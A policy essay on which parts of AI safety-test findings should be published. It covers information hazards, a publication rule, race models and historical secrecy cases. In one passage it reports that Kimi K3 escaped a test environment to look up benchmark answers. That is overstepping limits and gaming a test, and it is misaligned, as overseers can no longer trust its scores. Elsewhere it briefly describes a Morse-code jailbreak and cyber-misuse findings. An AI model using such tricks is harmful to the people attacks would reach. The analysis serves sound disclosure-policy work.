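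The Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which O'Neill helped to write, sets four conditions for useful openness. Readers must be able to find the information, understand it, assess whether it is reliable, and use it. The 60-page report would fail because readers couldn't assess the choice of tests, and the blacked-out document would fail because they couldn't understand it. A one-line verdict would also fail because readers could easily find and understand it but couldn't assess whether it was reliable.

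Regulators can most easily create a misleading impression when they choose what to publish after seeing the results. A fixed list of contents for every report, including failed tests and the reasons for any omission, would remove much of that choice. Testers might still write more blandly in public reports than in private ones, but public reports can be blunt, as the Pentagon's weapons testers showed with theirs on the Army's combat goggles.

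## The objection that disclosure itself does harm

The main objection to publication is that criminals and hostile governments can read a blunt public report as easily as legislators can, and it may help them more. The usual vocabulary for this objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Several of the types he lists are relevant to AI tests.

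A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable physicist who hears that fission can power a bomb can work out much of the rest, and just knowing that someone has succeeded makes an attempt more attractive. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm, so a list of the ones that most worry experts saves effort.

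Bostrom catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so his paper does not justify a general policy of withholding information by officials. He also warned that clumsy concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

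### Which parts of a finding are hazardous

The hazards differ a great deal between the seven parts of a finding.

| Part | Main hazard | How it might help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Usually none | Could name a danger nobody had thought of |
| Verdict | Attention | Marks a model as worth misusing or stealing |
| Scores | Attention | Rank models by their usefulness for an attack |
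| Method | Idea, sometimes data | May include a trick for getting more out of a model |
| Limits and conflicts of interest | Slight attention | May point to safeguards nobody has tested |
| Test items | Idea and data | Show which steps are hard and, with answers, how to do them |
| Harmful outputs | Data | Supply the instructions themselves |

The method row is the most mixed, because some details of a method reveal far more than others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, gives the example of a model that reliably explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, a weakness that researchers found only after the model's release. Even a general description of this trick gives it away, because the whole trick fits into one sentence. The same agenda warns that ways of drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a model may be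 too sensitive to share. By comparison, the number of attempts or the size of the budget reveals almost nothing.

For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues think a security risk could come from detailed information on acquiring a weapon, on carrying out critical steps of an attack, and on particular pathogens where the information isn't widely known. All of these details belong in the last two rows of the table or in an unusually precise description of the threat, and none of them is a score.

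### A rule for deciding

A part of a finding is worth publishing if its expected benefit to the public is greater than the expected harm it adds:

*B* > Δ*p* × *H*

Here *B* is the public benefit, *H* is the harm an attack would do, and Δ*p* is the chance of the attack if testers publish the part, minus the chance if they don't. Δ*p* therefore excludes any risk from information that attackers could have learned in some other way.

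Subtracting the risk that would exist without publication can change whether a finding should be published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals would do 1,000 points of harm, and that there is already a 10% chance that someone will use a certain model for one this year. If publishing the model's hacking score raises the chance to 10.1%, it adds 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 point of expected harm, so publishing is right if it brings the public 5 points of benefit. An official who blamed the score for the whole 10.1% would count 101 points of harm and withhold it.

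The next table, also with invented numbers, compares the score with a harmful output, here a working attack plan that the model wrote during the test. Publishing the output does little for the public, because most readers can learn what they need from the score and a general description.

| What testers would publish | Status of the model | *B* | Δ*p* | Δ*p* × *H* | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
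| Score | On sale, with safeguards | 5 | 0.1% | 1 | Yes |
| Score | Withheld by its developer | 8 | 0.2% | 2 | Yes |
| Score | Open-weight | 5 | 0.3% | 3 | Yes |
| Harmful output | On sale, with safeguards | 1 | 2% | 20 | No |
| Harmful output | Withheld by its developer | 1 | 3% | 30 | No |
| Harmful output | Open-weight | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5 | Barely |

When a model is on sale, criminals can try it themselves, so publishing its score adds little to what they know. Publishing its output adds much more, because they would otherwise have to bypass the safeguards to get it.

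If the developer is withholding the model, attackers can't use it unless they steal it. Publishing a high score might help a thief choose a target, or convince a rival government that such a model is possible. The benefit of disclosure is also larger, since outsiders have no other way to learn about the model. But the model's output is most hazardous to publish in this case, because nobody outside the company could produce it.

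Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and usually strip out its safeguards, so its score is a more useful advertisement than in the other cases. But publishing an output adds almost nothing if a plain request to the model would produce it. If the testers needed three weeks and a specially built harness to get it, Δ*p* might be 1% instead of 0.05%, and the expected harm would be 10 points. The effort needed to elicit an output is therefore a fair guide to how dangerous it would be to print.

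Someone worried about engineered pandemics may reply that *H* is so large in that case that even a tiny Δ*p* rules out publication. With *H* at a million points, a score that added 0.1% to the chance of disaster would do 1,000 points of expected harm, and no ordinary benefit could match that. But defenders read reports too, and part of the benefit is that the same disaster becomes less likely. If *q* is that reduction and *b* is every other benefit, the rule becomes

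*b* > (Δ*p* − *q*) × *H*.

When *H* is enormous, the case for publishing depends almost entirely on whether *q* is larger than Δ*p*. Suppose publication lowers the chance of a pandemic by 0.15% through better screening and stricter laws, and raises it by 0.1% through misuse. Then a larger disaster makes the case for publishing stronger. If the two percentages were reversed, it would strengthen the case for secrecy instead, so the size of the catastrophe can't settle the argument by itself.

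Nobody can measure Δ*p* or *q* precisely, and an official who wants to withhold a score can always guess high. The rule is still useful because it makes people explain what an attacker would gain from a particular part, given everything already public, including facts that become dangerous only in combination.

### Do scores advertise dangerous models?

The score would fail the test in the first row of the table only if publishing it raised the chance of an attack by more than half a percentage point. For that to happen, would-be attackers would have to see the score, learn something new from it, switch models because of it, and do more damage with the model they switched to.

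Developers don't act as if they expect disclosure to do harm, since they publish scores for dangerous capabilities themselves. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81%. Moonshot also published a score of 85.7% for an open model from its rival DeepSeek. Someone looking for a free model to hack with could learn from these scores that DeepSeek's was slightly better than the release version of Kimi.

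Those figures were useful to everyone else as well. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so readers could see that the cuts had undone only a small part of the increase. If Moonshot had announced the cuts without the scores, the public would probably have thought the new model was worse at hacking than the old one.

Governments have gone further. On 23 July 2026 the American and British institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The press had reported several weeks earlier that CAISI had been told to stop publishing, so the halt was evidently not absolute, at least for a Chinese model. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST said this put it ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks as of June.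 TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24% and that the institutes also found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Forkast reports that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

Four days before anyone could download K3, two governments announced that it would be the best free hacking model yet and would not refuse to help. If publishing scores advertises a model to criminals, this announcement should have done so. But the institutes also published reassuring results. On 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average overall score of 76.2% for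 the top American models. A criminal who read these results closely would have wanted an American model, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do.

Researchers do not seem to have measured whether publishing a score changes how often people misuse a model, which would be hard to do. K3's score and its weights came out within days of each other, amid much other publicity, so a rise in criminal use that August could have had several causes. The best evidence is about how criminals choose models in general, and most of it comes from companies that sell protection against them.

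Some evidence about how criminals choose AI models supports the objection. ReliaQuest, a security company that studies criminal forums, lists capability among the things people there consider, along with reliability, cost and control, and a published score gives them information about capability. But Transmit Security, another vendor, thinks convenience often matters more to them than benchmark performance. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) examined more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and found that over 77% concerned ways to get around the restrictions on public models. If that is typical, criminals mostly want jailbreaks, and the case for keeping a working jailbreak secret is much stronger than the case for withholding a score.

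Lawfare describes a single hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. Both are famous products that nobody needs a government report to find. An obscure model is a harder case, because a high score might be how most people first hear of it. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, offers weak evidence of how much ability attracts users. NIST reported that the model scored 50.5 on a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 42.2 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but had less than 5% as many downloads a month after release. The evidence is weak because most downloaders aren't criminals and gpt-oss did better on another hacking test.

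The advertising effect is probably real but small for well-known models. It could be larger for an obscure open-weight model, and the sensible response may be to warn the people who run vulnerable systems a few days before publishing. UK AISI has already published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two earlier contenders for the best open-weight model at hacking, so withholding only the alarming scores would draw attention to them.

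### Spoiled tests

Publication can also do harm without an attacker. Developers may train later models on published test items, deliberately or by accident, which would make those models' scores inaccurate.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 40 of them public. A model that could solve half the questions without memorisation gets 95% of the public ones right because it has memorised them. Its overall score is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68%, which might put it over a threshold that its true score of 50% would not reach. If a developer instead trains a model to refuse the 40 public questions, the model will look safer than it is.

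A model with internet access can look for a benchmark's answers online even if it hasn't trained on them. Constantin writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test environment and did this.

The remedy takes fairly little effort. Testers who publish only a sample of the items can compare the model's results on the public and private ones. In the invented example, the gap between 95% and 50% would reveal the leak. Testers can also alter old items, as OpenAI did when it tested its o3 model on a public set of questions about laboratory procedures. It turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues approve of such changes but want developers to document them, since readers may otherwise compare scores from tests that are no longer the same.

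None of this applies to scores or verdicts, because a model can't learn to pass a test from knowing that another model scored 68.

### Less testing and hurried reports

A company that has to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. At present it can run a test in private, learn from an alarming result and fix the problem. If it had to publish that result, it might face lawsuits and bad press, and a nervous manager might decide not to run the test.

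The strength of this incentive depends on how the duty is written. If a law only requires companies to publish the tests they run, the easiest way to comply is to run fewer. If it lists dangers that every developer of a powerful model must test for, and requires developers to disclose any they skip, each omission becomes public and needs explaining. Companies might still choose weak tests. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests it could not avoid on its diesel cars. The duty would therefore have to cover methods as well as results.

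Government institutes have a related worry because they mostly depend on developers for access to models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about sharing among national institutes, puts the results of model tests in a grey area. Sharing them would build trust and agreement among the institutes, but an institute that shared some results on its own initiative could damage its relations with the developer. UK AISI's record shows that this damage isn't inevitable, but developers might be less willing to give access to an institute that couldn't choose what to publish. The surest protection is a legal right of access, which neither the UK nor the US institute can count on today.

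Rushed reports are a more ordinary problem. Developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and McCaslin and colleagues think this makes errors and misjudgements more likely. A law that forbade a company to release a model before publishing a complete report would add to the pressure, since every day spent checking the report would delay the product. It would also miss models that a company uses internally for months before release, or never releases.

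Regulators could require developers to publish the verdict, the main scores and the most serious limits when they release a model, and the full methods and evidence within, say, a month. Developers would also report every quarter on powerful models in internal use. Legislators would get the essentials in time to act, and testers would have a chance to correct their mistakes before specialists found them. The writing need not take long, since McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for their checklist and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

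### Knowledge of rivals and the race

Finally, if a company learns from a published finding that a rival is slightly ahead, it may cut its own safety work to catch up.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Two states compete to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is

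*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, which is close to a coin toss, and about 88% of the time when *m* is 20.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides. Each side values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and the rival winning safely at 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between them. Each side must therefore weigh a better chance of winning against a higher chance of disaster.

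Suppose first that capabilities are public and *m* is extremely large, so that the slightest lead decides the race. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1, so two rivals who can see that they are nearly level will choose very little safety. With *η* at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 or more chooses complete safety. A leader ahead by only 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

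If each side knows only its own capability, a weak state assumes it is probably behind and cuts safety to compensate. A state that is hopelessly far behind can't tell, so it keeps taking risks that gain it very little. When luck plays a large part, such a state sometimes wins and then uses a technology it has made unsafe.

Public information leads rivals who are far apart to take fewer risks and rivals who are close to take more. Which effect is larger depends on *m*, which reflects how much a lead improves the chance of winning. When a small lead helps only slightly, even close rivals won't risk disaster for it, and private information is more dangerous. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous once *m* passes 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

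A third possibility is that neither side knows even its own capability. The race is then never more dangerous than it is with private information, and often less, so more knowledge does not always make it safer. But AI developers could reach that condition only by not testing their models, and then nobody would find the dangerous ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built them as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. With satellites, by contrast, the two sides really were close, and the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made the Soviet lead public and started a race. The first American satellite followed within four months. The cases fit the theory well, but Emery-Xu and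 colleagues chose them to illustrate it. They also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models whether competing companies can slow down together. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. Each firm may hold back if it expects the other to respond to a breach of their truce. But if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes breaking the truce more tempting. Longer delays in detection make restraint harder to sustain.

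Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less reassuring about openness. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If news travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster news generally helps, but when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can make things worse for a while. Each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first, so neither firm stops.

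These models are about how far along a rival is, not about publishing the results of a biology test. AI companies already advertise their progress with coding and mathematics scores every time they release a product, so a published score for help with virology adds little. Findings on how much a model speeds up its developer's own research, however, bear directly on who is ahead and, if AI progress starts to accelerate itself, on how much a small lead is worth. That would push *m* up, into the range where publicity is the more dangerous condition. Even then, Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden progress points the other way, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. It seems reasonable to publish the estimate of the speed-up, which legislators badly need, and withhold the methods that produced it.

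### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later led safety work at CAISI's predecessor, addressed the same worry in 2023, when he was advising the evaluation group that became METR. Some people concerned about AI risk thought the group should say little about what models could do, in case disclosure attracted investment and sped up progress. Christiano thought it should share much more, including its tasks, its results and its view of the models' strengths and weaknesses. He estimated that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from faster progress, though he called this a wild guess.

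In his view, most of the benefit comes from people not being taken by surprise. A company that underestimates its model won't guard it properly. Even a cautious company can fail if, for example, it wrongly believes the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond more to evidence of dangerous abilities than to almost anything else short of an actual disaster.

He thought the harm was small because people who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else, including legislators. Progress also depends on chips, money and trained staff, so information about capabilities is only one influence among many. Some of the acceleration is also offset by slower progress later, because early investment uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come then. For improvements to AI agents, he guessed that speeding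 up progress by a day now would slow it by about half a day later, when time to prepare would be worth more.

Christiano didn't claim to have proved any of this, and one part of his argument is weaker now. He wasn't very worried about speeding up agents, partly because the agents of 2023 worked in steps that humans could read and check. Critics replied at the time that developers would soon train agents directly on long tasks, which would make them harder to inspect, and developers have since done a lot of this. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on this part, because avoiding surprise is valuable however agents work.

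Another critic worried that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities to prove they had the best model. The critic suggested publishing only the highest result on each task, without naming the model. That would remove the incentive to compete and still alert governments. But it would also give up much of the accountability that publication is supposed to provide, because nobody could ask a particular company what it had done about its model.

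Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI systems taking control from humans, and about information that would speed up research. He gave reasons to think that *q* in the publication rule is large and that acceleration does little harm. He said little about criminals, and his argument does not support publishing a working attack.

### Where the objection succeeds

The objection holds completely for most harmful outputs, because they add the most to what an attacker can do and independent experts can check them in confidence. The exception is an output that anyone could get from a freely available model with a plain request, but printing even that has so little benefit that testers would lose little by leaving it out.

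The objection also holds for hazardous test items, especially when published with their answers, and for the biological details that McCaslin and colleagues list. Most harmless items should stay private too, but only to keep the test usable.

The objection holds for jailbreaks and elicitation tricks for as long as they work. A developer can usually block a jailbreak on a model it runs on its own computers, and testers can then describe it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a trick that makes the model better at hacking stays useful to attackers for as long as people use it. A jailbreak for an open-weight model is hardly worth hiding, since users can remove the safeguards anyway.

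Verdicts and scores should very rarely be secret. If testers find that a model can break into one widely used brand of hospital software, they can publish the score at once and name the brand once its manufacturer has a fix.

The hardest case is a danger that nobody outside the testing team has thought of. Then even the title of the test could be an idea hazard, and the first row of the table, normally the safest, becomes one of the most sensitive. Such cases should be uncommon, because most tests cover threats that governments have discussed in public for decades. In such a case, testers can report that they examined a new biological risk and how the model performed, without naming the risk, much as the reviewers of two bird flu papers in 2011 wanted the conclusions published without the methods.

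## Who should decide what counts as hazardous information

Testers should publish a part of a finding when its benefit to the public exceeds the harm it adds. But nobody can measure either precisely, and one honest person's estimate of the harm might be ten times another's. What the public gets to read therefore depends on who makes the estimate. For most findings that is the developer, and for American government tests it is usually a security official.

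### Six candidates

Whoever decides what counts as hazardous information should understand the technology, gain nothing from either decision, weigh the benefits of release as well as the harms, decide while the model is still relevant, and be accountable to the public for mistakes, but nobody meets all five standards.

| Decider | Technical knowledge | Interest in the outcome | Attention to benefits | Speed | Answerability |
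|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Strong (sales, lawsuits, rivals) | Low, unless the finding is flattering | Days | Weak |
| Evaluator | High, given access | Some, since it wants to be invited back | High | Weeks | Mostly reputation |
| Security agency | High on hacking | Strong, since it may want to use a weakness | Low | Days to months | Weak |
| Independent board | Depends on members | Small, if its funding is separate | Depends on members | Months, unless it sits permanently | Fair, if it publishes votes |
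| Court | Low | Least | Fair, if both sides are heard | Months to years | Fair, through public rulings |
| Legislature | Low | Party politics | Fair | Too slow for single cases | Strongest |

The people who know enough to judge whether a finding is hazardous tend to have a stake in the decision. A developer's engineers can tell in an afternoon whether a transcript would help an attacker, but their employer may lose sales if it publishes an alarming score. A judge has nothing to gain either way but would need weeks of expert testimony to follow the transcript. Evaluators come closest to being both knowledgeable and impartial, though they rely on developers for access and so have a reason not to annoy them.

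The benefits of release are easy to neglect. A reviewer asked whether a document could cause harm will usually think of a way it could. The people who would benefit from the document, such as a legislator or a hospital's security staff, often don't know it exists, so they can't argue for releasing it.

The United States has already tried a court, a security agency and an expert board on other dangerous knowledge, with mixed results.

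### A judge and the hydrogen bomb

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from published sources and interviews, without seeing classified documents. His sources made no difference under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing the article.

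Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. Physicists on both sides gave evidence about how much was already public. Warren could not settle that, so he compared the two possible mistakes: wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, while wrongly letting it print could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

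That comparison leaves out how much more likely the article would make the worst outcome. A judge who considers only how bad that outcome would be will block almost anything written about a sufficiently terrible weapon, however little it adds. Warren had the same lopsided incentives as an official reviewing a test report, and less technical knowledge.

The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found a more detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified it by mistake. On 16 September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied bombs as a hobby, containing much the same ideas as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No public evidence suggests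 that the article helped any country build a bomb, though a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so. The lawsuit probably drew more attention to the article than the magazine could have, because it confirmed that Morland had got something important right.

One attraction of secrecy from creation is that no official has to decide anything, because Congress decided once, in 1946, for every later fact in the category. A similar statute for AI would be quick and predictable, but its effects would depend almost entirely on how the legislature defined the category. "Working instructions, produced by a model, for making a pathogen spread more easily" might be narrow enough, but "information on models' biological abilities" would make it a crime to report that a model had failed a test.

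### Cryptographers and the NSA

The NSA once had a virtual monopoly on serious research on codes. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing their own research, including the methods that now protect online payments. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its members might be breaking arms export law by discussing such research at conferences. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after protests.

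The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel, and in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Researchers would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted, giving reasons where it could. An advisory committee with a minority of NSA appointees would give an opinion on disputes, but researchers could still publish whatever the committee's opinion. Davida dissented because he opposed any restraint on research outside government.

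Researchers did submit papers, and the NSA asked for changes to only a few. Researchers were free to ignore the agency, so it had little point in objecting to everything. This is the best evidence that a security agency can give useful advice on publication, but the scheme depended on goodwill and faded during the decade. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

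The NSA could not safely make the final decision because its interests conflicted. Part of its job is to read foreign messages, which good public ciphers make harder. It also protects American systems, so it had some reason to welcome such ciphers, but the banks and shops that would one day need encryption had no voice in the review. A similar conflict could arise over AI. An agency that learns from a test how a model breaks into a common type of network may want to keep that route open for its own use, while everyone who runs such a network would want it closed.

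### The bird flu votes

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US government, which had funded the work, sent both teams' papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts.

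In December 2011, the government announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals print the conclusions without the methods. The board had no power to enforce this advice, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

At the end of March 2012 the board met again to consider revised versions. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers were clearer about the danger, and Fouchier's explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Members had also heard more about the benefits, particularly for health officials watching for the same mutations in wild birds. Nobody had found a workable way to give the missing methods only to the people who needed them, because export controls and freedom of information law both stood in the way. The papers appeared in May and June.

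A board should change its mind when it gets better evidence, and the split vote showed the public how close the second decision was. But one of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the government that officials had arranged the meeting to produce its outcome. He thought members had heard mainly from people with an interest in publication. The board was independent of the researchers but not of the government, which had paid for the research, chose the board's members and set the agenda.

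In December 2011 the board assumed that someone could pass the details of the methods to trusted laboratories around the world, but no channel for doing so existed. Vetted disclosure of AI findings could run into the same problem. If testers withhold an attack technique on the understanding that hospitals' software suppliers will receive it privately, someone has to draw up the list of suppliers and the confidentiality terms beforehand.

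### One publisher in ten, one objector in ten

The three cases also differ in how many people could act alone. Hansen wrote his letter and Gilmore posted Merkle's paper without needing anyone's permission. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take an action alone, and each honestly judges whether it is wise, the decision effectively belongs to whoever is most optimistic about the action.

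Suppose ten laboratories each hold the same hazardous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The opposite problem, blocking a harmless result, gets less attention. If publication needs the consent of all ten parties and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 65%.

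The two mistakes are unlikely to be equally common in practice, because most findings are not very hazardous. Suppose 5 out of 100 findings are dangerous to publish, and compare both rules with a majority vote by a panel of five whose members are just as fallible.

| Who decides | Dangerous findings released (of 5) | Harmless findings withheld (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten may publish | 3.3 | Almost none |
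| Any one of ten may block | Almost none | 62 |
| Majority of five | 0.04 | 0.8 |

If these are the only choices and no panel is available, letting anyone block a release is better only if a wrongful release does more than about 19 times as much damage as a wrongful withholding. Releasing a pandemic recipe plainly would do that much damage, but releasing a hacking score almost certainly wouldn't.

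All these figures assume that the parties' errors are independent, so that one laboratory's mistake makes another's no more likely. In practice, the parties read the same guidance, talk to each other and follow the same trends. If half of each party's errors come from a mistake that all of them make together, the 65% falls to about 45%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer cases. The panel's error rate, however, rises from 0.9% to about 5%, because its members cannot correct a mistake they all share. A board of five people with the same training is therefore much less useful than it looks, and the official who appoints it should want members who will disagree.

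Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone in the ten laboratories' position should give weight to what the others have decided. If a researcher finds a way to make an open-weight model better at hacking, then learns that several other teams found it months ago and kept quiet, she has some reason to think she is too optimistic about publishing it. That reasoning can go wrong, since the other teams may be keeping quiet because their employers told them to.

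AI testing can lead to publishing too much or too little, depending on the model. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it and publish, so the unilateralist's curse, in which one person publishes what others judge too dangerous, is a real risk for jailbreaks and elicitation tricks. Findings about an unreleased model reach the public only if the developer agrees, the evaluator is willing and, where a government took part, officials clear them. Any of these parties can block publication, so the usual mistake will be to withhold too much. Adding another reviewer who can only object would make that worse.

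### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a report with each new model. Developers may remove whatever they need to from the report to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries aren't public.

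The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also let developers make "appropriate redactions" to the safety plans they publish. But it gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division a right to see those plans with only the redactions federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original access clause was a good idea because a developer is more likely to redact honestly if it knows an official can compare the two versions right away, whereas California's five-year rule mainly preserves evidence for a later lawsuit.

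The European Union comes nearest to making that comparison routine. Developers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must give the European AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. They must give the public only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A new Illinois law, SB 315, goes further on outside scrutiny. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

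All these rules let the developer decide first what to redact, and they let it redact trade secrets as well as hazardous information. A legislature can reasonably let a company protect its trade secrets without also trusting it to decide which of its test results are too dangerous to publish.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require model cards (reports on individual models), independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model, and a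 draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Those powers concern who may test or stop a model. A regulator with them would collect many findings, but unless it also had a clear duty to publish, an administration could silence it as easily as it could silence CAISI.

Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports a separate Senate measure on disclosure, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce against certain AI companies. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it has experience catching companies whose public claims don't match their records, but it has much less experience judging whether a biological test result is dangerous.

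### Anthropic, METR and a Commons committee

Contracts matter more than statutes when an outside evaluator writes the report. For the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but the contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quoted Anthropic as saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

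Anthropic's reason for the redaction is difficult to assess from outside because safety and commercial interest both favor it. If rivals learn how to speed up their research, the race may become more dangerous, and Anthropic will also lose an advantage. The company may sincerely believe the safety argument, but readers of the redacted report can't judge whether that argument would be enough by itself, while an evaluator or official with nothing at stake could.

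According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November to provide METR's complete report or explain each redaction within a week. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White's only stated reason for the redactions was that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White also conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

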